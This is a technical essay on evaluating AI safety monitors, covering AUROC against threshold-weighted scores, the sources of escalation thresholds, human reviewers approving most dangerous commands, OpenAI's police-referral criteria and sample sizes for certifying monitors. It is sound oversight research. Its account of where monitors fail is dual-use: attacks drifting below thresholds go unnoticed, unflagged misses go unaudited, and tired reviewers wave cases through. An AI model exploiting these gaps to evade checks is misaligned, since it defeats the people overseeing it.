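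A crossing matters only if it separates the thresholds a team will use from the ones that dominate the measure. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the study behind Gao's high-stakes task, reports low detection at a 1% false-alarm rate on all but one of its datasets. But it describes false-alarm rates of 20% to 40% as reasonable for a first stage that only passes cases to another monitor. For such a first stage, a crossing at 1% wouldn't matter, and AUROC would be less misleading.

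Miscalibration can cause a reversal even without a crossing. Two monitors that rank every case in the same order have the same AUROC and perform equally well under any false-alarm budget. But if one gives a calibrated probability for each case and the other gives half that probability, the calibrated one can score better on net benefit and the bounded Brier score. A developer can remove this cause of disagreement by recalibrating both monitors on the same data before comparing them.

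### From benchmarks to deployed monitors

It is hard to say how often the measures disagree about monitors in real use. Gao's tasks are not a random sample, and researchers who write about the limits of AUROC have a reason to highlight its failures. Studies of AI monitors mostly compare AUROC with detection at a fixed budget, and the evidence that a threshold-weighted score would change the choice of monitor still comes from medicine and weather forecasting.

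Benchmark attacks may differ from the ones that matter in deployment. Tehabsim and colleagues used published attacks written by people who weren't trying to evade the detectors, and counted every attack prompt equally, whether or not it would have worked. When they checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. So the detector that catches the most attack prompts may not prevent the most harm.

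*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses data from deployment, red-teaming and outside vendors. It sets thresholds for whole sessions, because one false flag can interrupt harmless work, and reports partial AUROC up to a 10% false-alarm rate. But about 21% of the segments in its main test are harmful, far more than most monitors would encounter. A developer would have to correct for the base rate before comparing the monitors by net benefit or a Brier score.

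A developer can instead choose a monitor by a weighted error, as Google's work on Gemini probes shows. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares methods mainly by a score that weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. The false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks gets two-fifths of the miss rate's weight.

Even when the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate, a single miss can count as much worse than a single false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and not to individual cases. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, there are 999 safe cases for each dangerous one, so a miss counts as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a cost ratio of about 1%. If one case in 100 is dangerous, a miss counts as only about ten times as bad, and the cost ratio is about 9%. Monitor B would be better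 at the first cost ratio and monitor A at the second, so the developer needs an estimate of the base rate to know how the weights trade off misses against false alarms.

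## Where the threshold comes from and whether reviewers act on it

A developer who puts most of the weight on thresholds near 2% first needs a reason to think 2% is about right. The figure can come from an estimate of costs, from the number of cases staff can read, or from decisions people have already made. These methods can give different thresholds for the same monitor. They also usually rely on the assumption that a reviewer who sees a dangerous case will stop it, but recent evidence suggests that reviewers often don't.

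### Stated costs

The most direct way to set a threshold is to assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and apply the cost-loss rule. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, did this for a monitor of coding agents, using 125 proposed actions sorted by hand into 42 that were safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that had to be blocked. The penalty was 50 points for running an action that should have been blocked, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 1 for asking a person about a safe action.

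If an action is either safe or should be blocked, these costs imply a threshold of a 2% chance that it should be blocked. If it is either safe or needs approval, the threshold is about a 17% chance that it needs approval. The policy with the lowest total cost was to escalate almost everything. Turan concedes that the ratio of 50 to 1 was a choice and that a lower one would change the result. The result also depends on the test actions. Two-thirds were dangerous, so even a good monitor would have found few that were clearly below 2%. In ordinary traffic, most actions would get through under the same costs.

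Taggart and colleagues advise a business to base its threshold on its own costs and losses. For public weather warnings, they also recommend asking the community how much risk it will accept, because too many false alarms can make people stop responding. They cite a 2015 study in which false alarms reduced trust only moderately, while including a well-explained probability with the forecast did more to increase it. They conclude that a range of thresholds may be suitable, and a threshold-weighted score needs only a range.

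The right threshold can also depend on when the warning goes out. In one example, Taggart and colleagues treated withdrawing an early warning of heavy rain as 15 times as bad as warning only on the day before. With a threshold of 25% on the day before, the best threshold two days ahead was 35% for the automated forecast and 40% for the official one. There is a similar choice when a monitor scores an agent's trajectory as it unfolds, but waiting for more evidence is riskier if the agent could do irreversible damage in the meantime.

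### Review capacity

If a team reads only the K highest-scoring cases, its threshold is the score of the last case it reads, so the threshold changes with the volume of traffic. Staff may read cases with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous on a quiet day and leave cases with a 5% chance unread on a busy one, even though missing a dangerous case does as much harm on either day.

Taggart and colleagues think a moving threshold makes sense for a department that must spend its asset-protection budget by the end of the year or risk a cut, but they object when the performance measure produces one by accident. A developer who sets the threshold by capacity should therefore record the probability at which reviewers stopped each day and compare it with the threshold calculated from the costs.

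Review capacity is also less fixed than it looks, because a reviewer given twice as many cases can still finish them all in a day by approving them twice as fast.

### Inferring a threshold from past decisions

A warning service that has run for years has an effective threshold even if nobody wrote one down. Taggart and colleagues show how to estimate it from the service's record of hits, misses and false alarms.

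Counting a service's errors is the obvious way to infer its threshold, but an unreliable one. The method assumes that a service raising three false alarms for every miss regards a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, which would imply a threshold of 25%. The official rainfall forecast and the automated system both used a 25% threshold to issue warnings. The method gives the correct 25% for the official forecast, which had 531 false alarms and 178 misses, but this was luck, because it gives 59% for the automated system, which had 205 false alarms and 296 misses.

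The method fails because a threshold balances the two kinds of error only for cases right at the threshold, while the totals include every case. Issuing a warning whenever the chance of an event exceeds 50% treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Yet Taggart and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, a perfectly calibrated forecast of a rare event will produce more misses than false alarms under this rule. Many of the events happen on days when the forecast chance was well below 50%.

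Their better method comes from signal detection theory, which describes how to tell signals from noise. The method assumes that the scores of safe and dangerous cases follow two bell curves of equal width. For the automated forecast, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The detection rate was 44%, so the threshold lies 0.16 standard deviations above the middle of the dangerous curve.
2. The false-alarm rate was 0.26%, so the threshold lies 2.79 standard deviations above the middle of the safe curve.
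3. At those points the heights of the curves are 0.394 and 0.0081. A score right at the threshold is therefore about 49 times as likely for a dangerous case as for a safe one.
4. There were 524 dangerous cases and 78,189 safe ones, or odds of 1 to 149. Multiplying by 49 gives odds of about 0.33, which is a probability of 25%.

In general,

c/(1 − c) = (height of dangerous curve / height of safe curve) × (dangerous cases / safe cases).

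The same steps give 11% for the official forecast. In simulations with similar base rates, Taggart and colleagues found that the method tends to set the threshold 5 to 10 percentage points too low. Correcting for this raises the estimates to about 30% to 35% for the automated system and 16% to 21% for the official forecast. These figures fit the earlier finding that the automated system understated the chance of heavy rain and the official forecast overstated it.

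The method can therefore reveal a gap between the threshold in a service's rules and the one the service applies in practice, though it cannot show that either is right. Taggart and colleagues suggest using the method as a benchmark before setting or changing a formal rule.

### The threshold implied by auto mode

A similar inference works for Claude Code's auto mode, which has a fast first stage and a slower second stage. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a million actions, Anthropic's error rates imply that the full pipeline raises about 81,000 fewer false alarms than the first stage alone but misses about 104 more dangerous actions, or about 780 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The full pipeline is therefore better only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm, or equivalently, if a false alarm is more than about 0.13% as bad as a miss.

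For any base rate π, the condition is

c/(1 − c) > 1.28 × π/(1 − π),

where 1.28 is the increase in the miss rate (10.4 percentage points) divided by the fall in the false-alarm rate (8.1 points). If one action in 100 is dangerous, the minimum cost ratio is about 1.3%.

This is only a lower limit. The bell-curve formula would put the pipeline's own threshold at about 2% when one action in 1,000 is dangerous. That is a rough guess, because the classifier outputs only yes or no, and nobody knows whether any underlying score follows a bell curve.

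Even the lower limit is uncertain, because the miss rates come from 52 real actions and the stages' miss counts differ by only five or six. If the miss rates come from the 1,000 staged data thefts instead, the multiplier is 0.48 and the minimum cost ratio is about 0.05%.

The comparison is also partly hypothetical. The first stage sends its flags to a second model and not to a person, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to block 8.5% of safe actions. If it had blocked them, a session would have reached the 20 blocks that bring in a person after about 235 safe actions on average, compared with about 5,000 at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

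### Thresholds written in words

Anthropic distinguished auto mode's two stages by changing only the last instruction in their prompt, not by setting a number.

OpenAI's rule for reporting ChatGPT users to the police is also expressed in words. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". An earlier version, quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, referred to "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

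"Harm to others" is an outcome threshold and "credible" is a decision threshold. "Imminent" adds a timing condition, which neither kind of threshold covers.

That wording came under scrutiny after the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed and banned it, but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account.

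So the reviewers had judged the case serious enough for a ban but not for a referral. Requiring the danger to be imminent also works badly here, since the attack came about eight months after the ban.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The effective threshold has therefore dropped below the risk this account presented, but outsiders can't tell how far it dropped or how many harmless users are now above it. OpenAI also promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

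British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in September 2026, alleging that the company flagged the account and chose not to warn the police. Every claim is untested, and no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without it, the province cannot check how the reviewers applied their test. She has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). If a court or Parliament imposes a duty to warn, a miss will have worse consequences for OpenAI, and the company will have a reason to refer people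 at a lower probability of harm, even if the harm itself is unchanged.

OpenAI has since added responses less severe than a referral. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Mistakenly ending a chat or pausing an account probably does less harm than a mistaken police visit, so a lower threshold for these steps is reasonable.

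OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many conversations were involved or how many arrests or charges followed. OpenAI linked to a news story about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. Police held him for 54 days after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. Whether or not he is guilty, the case shows that a mistaken referral can do far more harm than wasting a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

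OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. If the reports included the share of referrals that proved justified, readers would have some evidence about the threshold. That share would overstate the threshold, though, because most referred cases should be above it, some well above it.

### What people do when asked

For most monitors, the last step is a person who reads the case and decides. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to pay more attention when the question is larger and comes up less often.

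The better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the auto mode classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
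|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Escalation usually means that a person makes the final decision on each flagged command. If the tester had done that here, and the tester's decisions had stayed the same, the two together would have stopped only 137.

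Anthropic takes the fall in the testers' block rate, from about 17% to about 5%, as a sign that people do worse as sessions get longer. Fatigue or habit is a plausible reason. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The testers also differed from ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. The testers saw a prompt for every command that needed permission, whereas a reviewer who saw only flagged cases might look harder at each one.

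Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, but the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

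By June 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. Tiredness and habit explain this behaviour at least as well as a lack of concern about dangerous commands, which is a serious problem for any threshold inferred from past decisions. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it wrote that the change was arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, but later evidence suggests that few people do.

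### Reviewers who disagree or tire

Even careful reviewers may not agree on what is dangerous. Turan had three language-model personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45.

Much of that disagreement is about how much risk to accept. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well with each other (0.71) but much less with the pragmatic one (0.42 and 0.47). The personas behaved like reviewers with different thresholds, so a monitor's measured detection rate depends on whose labels count as correct. Real reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did, and the personas' majority label matched Turan's own only 74% of the time.

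Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, the lowest share available. For capacities of 10 and 50, the best shares to escalate were 64% and 72%.

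Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation cannot show whether real reviewers tire this way, or how quickly. The best shares are also high because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, and would presumably be much lower in ordinary traffic. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumed decline, though it compares different people. It also suggests that Turan's starting point is too generous, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

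### When language models escalate

Developers increasingly use other models as reviewers, and these models have their own thresholds. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the thresholds of eight models, none of which is among the strongest available today. The models predicted human decisions or preferences, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or whether people had labelled a comment toxic. Each model received a hint, was told how accurate the hint was, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on that prediction or pass the case to a person.

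The researchers estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. A model that escalates below 75% accuracy behaves as if an error is four times as bad as an escalation. The other models' thresholds can be converted to ratios in the same way.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
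| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

On the fitted line, the last two models would escalate more than half the time even when certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A developer who replaces one reviewing model with another could therefore change the effective threshold severalfold without editing a setting.

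Some models chose better when the prompt said that an error was four times as bad as an escalation. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 62% to 64%, but reached 79% when the researchers also turned on its reasoning mode.

Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on examples that calculated the expected cost step by step. The fine-tuned model made almost no mistakes, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. But the prompt still included the hint's accuracy. When that was left out, the model made up a figure, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. A model reviewing an agent's actions would have to estimate its own accuracy, and most of the models in the study overestimated theirs.

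### Scoring the monitor and the reviewer together

In the earlier review example, the right threshold rose from 2% to 4% when reviewers stopped only half of the dangerous cases they saw. If they stop a share r, it rises from C/L to

C/(rL) = c/r.

The change can reverse the choice between the two invented monitors. The table shows the gain per 10,000 outputs if staff review all of each monitor's high-scoring outputs. A review still costs 20 and a miss costs 1,000. The last two rows use the block rates of Anthropic's testers early in a session and after 50 prompts.

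| Share of dangerous cases stopped | Right threshold | Gain with monitor A | Gain with monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 58,500 | 72,000 |
| 55% | 3.6% | 31,500 | 31,500 |
| 17% | 12% | 8,700 | −2,700 |
| 5% | 40% | 1,500 | −13,500 |

Monitor B is better only if reviewers stop more than 55% of the dangerous outputs they see. If they stop less than 20%, a team would do better to review nothing than to read everything B flags.

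Fatigue reduces B's gain more than A's, because B sends reviewers 900 outputs and A sends them 75. Suppose reviewers would stop 80% of dangerous outputs with A's workload but only 50% with B's. If they stopped 80% with both, B would gain 54,000 and A 46,500. At 50%, B would gain only 27,000, which is less than A. Measuring r once and applying it to every monitor would leave out this effect of workload.

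Weak reviewers also strengthen the case for automatic blocking, which prevents the whole loss whenever the monitor is right. Suppose a block costs 200. Review by perfect reviewers would always be better, because it would prevent the same loss at a tenth of the cost. If reviewers stop only 17% of the dangerous outputs they see, blocking is better for any output with more than about a 22% chance of being dangerous.

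A developer can score the whole arrangement by its average cost per case:

C × share of cases flagged + L × base rate × (1 − detection rate × r).

If reviewers also reject some safe actions, the developer has to include the harm from those rejections too. To measure r, the developer can place staged dangerous cases in the reviewers' ordinary queue, at the workload each monitor would create, and count how many the reviewers stop. GovAI's proposed measure is the share of staged attacks that reach human review, which leaves out whether reviewers then stop them.

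A threshold-weighted score can account for imperfect reviewers by covering a wider range of thresholds. If the developer is sure that the cost ratio is 2% but knows only that reviewers stop between half and all of the dangerous cases, the range should run from 2% to 4%. If the cost ratio is also uncertain, between 1% and 3%, the range should run from 1% to 6%.

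## Can a monitor be scored where dangerous cases are rare?

Suppose a developer plans to escalate at 2% and tests monitors A and B on 2,000 outputs, 20 of them dangerous. At that threshold, an output affects the comparison only if one monitor flags it and the other doesn't. If the monitors make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about eight of the 20 dangerous outputs, and those eight mostly decide the result. B's true regret is lower by 13.5 per 10,000 outputs, but the standard error of the measured difference (the typical size of its chance error) is about 13, so the test would pick A about 15% of the time.

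By design, a focused score leaves out how far above or below 2% each output scored. Each case provides less information as a result, and the developer needs more cases.

### Safe cases and the false-alarm rate

Safe cases are usually plentiful, so the false-alarm rate is the easier of the two error rates to pin down. Suppose the developer runs the monitor on m independent safe cases that played no part in its training, and then flags only cases that score higher than all of them. This threshold is too low if more than a share α of all safe cases would score above it. That can happen only if all m cases came from the lower-scoring 1 − α of safe cases, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability to 5% requires

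m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

| Limit on false alarms | Safe cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Certifying that a monitor's false-alarm rate is no higher than α takes about 3/α safe trajectories. Tong and colleagues give the general formula. Certifying a rate as low as OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts would take about 30,000.

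These are bare minimums. With 59 safe cases, the developer has to set the threshold at the highest safe score. The true false-alarm rate then averages only 1.7%, so the monitor catches fewer dangerous cases than it could at 5%. Gao had 372 safe cases for the refusal task and could set the 5% threshold at the 12th-highest score. Extra safe cases can't help a monitor that gives dangerous cases low scores, though.

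### Dangerous cases and the detection rate

Suppose a monitor catches 40 of 50 dangerous cases. The usual confidence interval formula is unreliable for small samples. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) suggests the Agresti–Coull interval instead, which adds two hits and two misses before calculating. That gives 42 catches out of 54 cases, and a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%.

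This is a wide range for a decision. At a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 2%, the difference between detecting 67% and detecting 89% changes regret by about 22 per 10,000 outputs, more than the gap between A and B. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of 80% would take about 246 dangerous cases. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer sampling at random would have to label about 2.5 million outputs to find that many.

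Many published tests have fewer than 50 dangerous cases. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the monitors that caught 22 of 38 dangerous cases could have a true detection rate from 41% to 74%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 dangerous cases beforehand, so he labelled the test insufficient. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that check whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path. Its main test set had nine unsafe trajectories and 91 safe ones. Some of the new monitors flagged five of the nine, which is consistent with a true rate of 21% to 86%. The study added 15 difficult unsafe cases to get more evidence.

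A reasonable solution is to measure detection on past incidents and staged attacks, and false alarms on ordinary traffic. This requires hundreds of dangerous cases instead of millions of random outputs, but it relies heavily on the staged attacks resembling real ones.

### Sample sizes in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem in more detail. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommended testing a model on at least 100 patients who have the outcome it predicts, and ideally 200 or more. More recently, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley advised dropping such rules of thumb and calculating the sample size for each model and setting.

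Whittle and colleagues did this for a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% were expected to. Estimating the AUROC to within 0.05 either way required 347 patients. Estimating net benefit required only 38 at a 10% threshold and 278 at a 30% threshold. (They also give 407 for the 30% threshold, but their formula gives about 280.)

So a measure at one threshold can need a smaller sample than AUROC. However, the comparison favors net benefit because it allowed an error of 0.1 either way, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1, but only 0.05 for AUROC. Using 0.05 for both would make the net benefit samples four times as large, about 150 and 1,100.

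The formula, which Whittle and colleagues take from Marsh and colleagues, also works for monitors. With detection rate D, false-alarm rate F, base rate π and target standard error SE, the number of cases needed is

N = [D(1 − D)/π + w²F(1 − F)/(1 − π) + w²F²/(π(1 − π))] / SE²,

where w = (1 − π)/π × c/(1 − c). For monitor B at a 2% threshold and a base rate of 1%, an error of 0.1 either way requires about 4,600 outputs, including 46 dangerous ones. Now suppose the base rate is one in 10,000, and a better monitor also detects 90% but flags only 0.1% of safe outputs. The same precision requires about 520,000 outputs, including 52 dangerous ones. The number of dangerous cases hardly changes, but finding them takes over 100 times as much reading.

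### What weather research adds

Lerch and colleagues, who described the forecaster's dilemma, also tested whether weighted scores more reliably identify the better forecast of extremes. In one simulation, outcomes followed a bell curve, and the worse forecast exaggerated the chance of extreme values. They made each sample large enough to contain about five outcomes in the weighted region. Tests using the ordinary log score did about as well as tests using weighted scores, or better.

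The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one adds up the log of the likelihood ratio over every outcome, which amounts to comparing their log scores. Leaving outcomes out can only weaken the test. The effect also appeared in real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011, where the weighted score ranked the models much as the unweighted one did, but usually with weaker statistical evidence.

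Weighted scores can also favour the wrong forecast. When few or no outcomes fall in the weighted region, the forecast that gives the region less probability gets the better score. Scoring monitors has an equivalent problem. If one in 10,000 outputs is dangerous, a random test of 5,000 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no dangerous ones. On a test with none, a monitor that never flags anything would get a perfect bounded Brier score.

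These results are a good reason to expect focused scores to need more data, but they don't justify replacing those scores with log loss. Lerch and colleagues weighted outcomes, not decision thresholds, and the lemma is about which forecast is true. Monitors A and B are both calibrated, so neither is false. The developer wants to know which is more useful at the 2% threshold. B is, but log loss gives A the better score, however large the sample.

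Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a stricter limit. No proper score can reliably detect differences that lie only in the extreme tail of a forecast, such as how quickly the chance of ever-larger losses falls, even if the forecaster reports a probability for every possible outcome. This is because mixing a tiny amount of a heavy-tailed forecast into a light-tailed one gives the mixture the heavy tail but barely changes its expected score.

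This limit would apply to a monitor that also forecasts how large the worst possible harm could be, but it doesn't apply to the probability of a yes-or-no event. A developer can still test whether events given a 2% probability happen about 2% of the time. For less extreme questions the difficulty is practical, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

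### Steps and trajectories

All these sample sizes depend on what counts as one case, such as a single step or a whole trajectory. If each step of a safe trajectory has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of safe ten-step trajectories (1 − 0.95¹⁰) raise at least one. With 20 steps, about 64% do.

Steps are rarely independent, and Gao shows how much this affects the false alarm rate for a whole trajectory. If the rate per step is 5%, the rate for ten steps can range from 5%, when a false alarm on one step always comes with false alarms on the other nine, to 50%, when no trajectory has more than one. A developer who knows only the rate per step can't tell where in that range the monitor falls.

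Suppose the developer wants alarms on at most 1% of safe trajectories, and each trajectory has 500 steps. If the steps were independent, the limit per step would be about 0.002%, and certifying it would take about 149,000 safe steps. Recording the highest score in each trajectory, as Schirmer and colleagues do, requires 299 safe trajectories and doesn't require assuming that steps within a trajectory are independent.

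A test with many scored steps can still have too few independent tasks to set a threshold. Gao tested monitors on ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates business software through a web browser. The test contained 2,237 scored steps but only 28 independent types of task with safe runs. The calibration data had 23 of these types, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on false alarms, so Gao could not certify any threshold, even though the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. Without a threshold, the monitors raised no alarms, which Gao did not count as a false-alarm rate of zero.

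Gao had treated ten attempts at the same AgentDojo task as one case. When Gao recounted with a single attempt per case and set new thresholds, the text monitor's detection rate under the 5% budget rose from 5% to 36%, and its false-alarm rate under the 10% budget fell from 20% to 9%. The results were still very unstable, with the monitor's detection rate under the 10% budget ranging from 5% to 94% across ten random seeds, each supplying one attempt per case.

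### When deployment differs from calibration

Even a certified threshold can fail if deployment differs from calibration. In AgentDojo, thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. A shortage of calibration data was not the cause, since Gao had 100 safe cases for calibration, and the chosen threshold for activations implied a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9% with 95% confidence.

More calibration cases of the same kind would not have solved this. The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% budget, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks involving the messaging app Slack. Its false-alarm rate on those tasks was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall. A company whose agents mostly used Slack would have exceeded its budget.

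Developers can notice a rise in false alarms without labelling anything, because the number of flags rises too. But if the dangerous cases change and start to score lower, the number of flags would hardly fall, so developers would have no such signal.

### Misses that nobody reviews

Staff usually label only the cases a monitor flags. This can make any monitor look good, because nobody records its misses. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study filters that select documents for review. They prove that labels on the selected documents can't place any useful limit on how much the filter missed. To estimate a monitor's misses, someone therefore also has to label a sample of the cases it didn't flag.

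The solution is to review a random share of unflagged cases and count each dangerous one as 1 divided by that share:

estimated misses = dangerous cases found / sampling rate.

Suppose staff review the 75 outputs that monitor A flags and a random 1,000 of the other 9,925. They would expect to find four dangerous outputs in the sample. Each represents about ten unflagged outputs, so the estimate is 40 misses and a detection rate of 60%. But a sample with four dangerous outputs is consistent with about 11 to 101 misses, or a detection rate of 37% to 85%. The estimate is also slightly biased because it is a ratio, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes about the same method in document searches.

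If only one output in 10,000 is dangerous, checking what a monitor missed takes a great deal of reading. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million outputs and catches 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. The remaining 990,000 outputs contain 20 misses, so reviewers would read about 50,000 outputs for each miss they found. Even if the monitor had missed nothing, reviewers would have to read about 138,000 unflagged outputs, and find no dangerous ones, to rule out 20 misses with 95% confidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no cleverer audit can do much better, because the number of outputs that must be labeled is always roughly proportional to the number of unflagged outputs divided by the number of misses to rule out.

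If a review costs 20 and a miss costs 1,000, that audit would cost about 2.8 million to rule out misses costing 20,000 in total. The audit makes sense only if its result will guide decisions about far more traffic, or if a miss could cost far more.

A smaller audit can give false reassurance. If staff read 3,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing dangerous, they can conclude that less than 0.1% of unflagged outputs are dangerous. Across 990,000 unflagged outputs, that still allows for nearly 1,000 missed dangerous outputs, about ten times as many as exist.

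Social media companies have a similar problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) interprets this as precision and detection rate. Facebook already estimates how common violations are by labelling a sample of the content people see. Dividing the number of violations removed by the estimated total would give the detection rate.

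Wei and colleagues reduce the labeling needed by sorting posts into groups with a trained classifier, sampling the suspicious groups more heavily, and weighting each label to account for its group's sampling rate. In their simulations, this estimated the detection rate much more efficiently than uniform sampling. For an AI monitor, the method works well on misses just below the threshold. If half of the 20 misses were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs, staff could find all ten by reading that group. The other ten misses would be spread over 980,000 outputs and would probably include attacks designed to fool the monitor. Grouping outputs by a different monitor's scores would help if the two monitors miss different kinds of cases.

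### How many alarms are false

Reviewing flagged cases is enough to measure precision. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (October 2026), Yan and colleagues examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and benchmark. They found that 239 of the alarms were false, with the share ranging from 39% to 58% across the combinations.

On another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the share of alarms that were false fell from 58% to 26% for Granite Guardian and from 45% to 9% for a version of AgentDoG. This share depends on the base rate, which is the fraction of cases that are dangerous. It would probably be far higher in real traffic, where dangerous cases are rare, than on any of these benchmarks. For example, if half of a benchmark's cases were dangerous and 47% of a monitor's alarms were false, about 99% of its alarms would be false at a base rate of 1%.

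Raising the threshold may not help. When Yan and colleagues ranked the 510 alarms by the monitors' own scores, the average AUROC for telling false alarms from true ones was 0.55, barely better than chance. A monitor can rank all traffic well and still be almost unable to rank the cases it flags, which are the ones people read.

Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to rank likely false alarms first, using 40 verified-safe trajectories for each combination and no labels on the alarms. Among the first 27 alarms reviewed, staff would find about 23 false ones, compared with 12 if they ranked the alarms by the monitors' own scores. This could help a team clear its queue or find out why a monitor overreacts, but it can't uncover dangerous cases that raised no alarm.

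### Is AUROC steadier?

Defenders of AUROC can reply that a measure people can estimate is better than one they can't. The test with 20 dangerous outputs only partly supports this argument. The table gives the chance that each measure picks the monitor that is really better, for a team that escalates at 2% and one that escalates at 7%.
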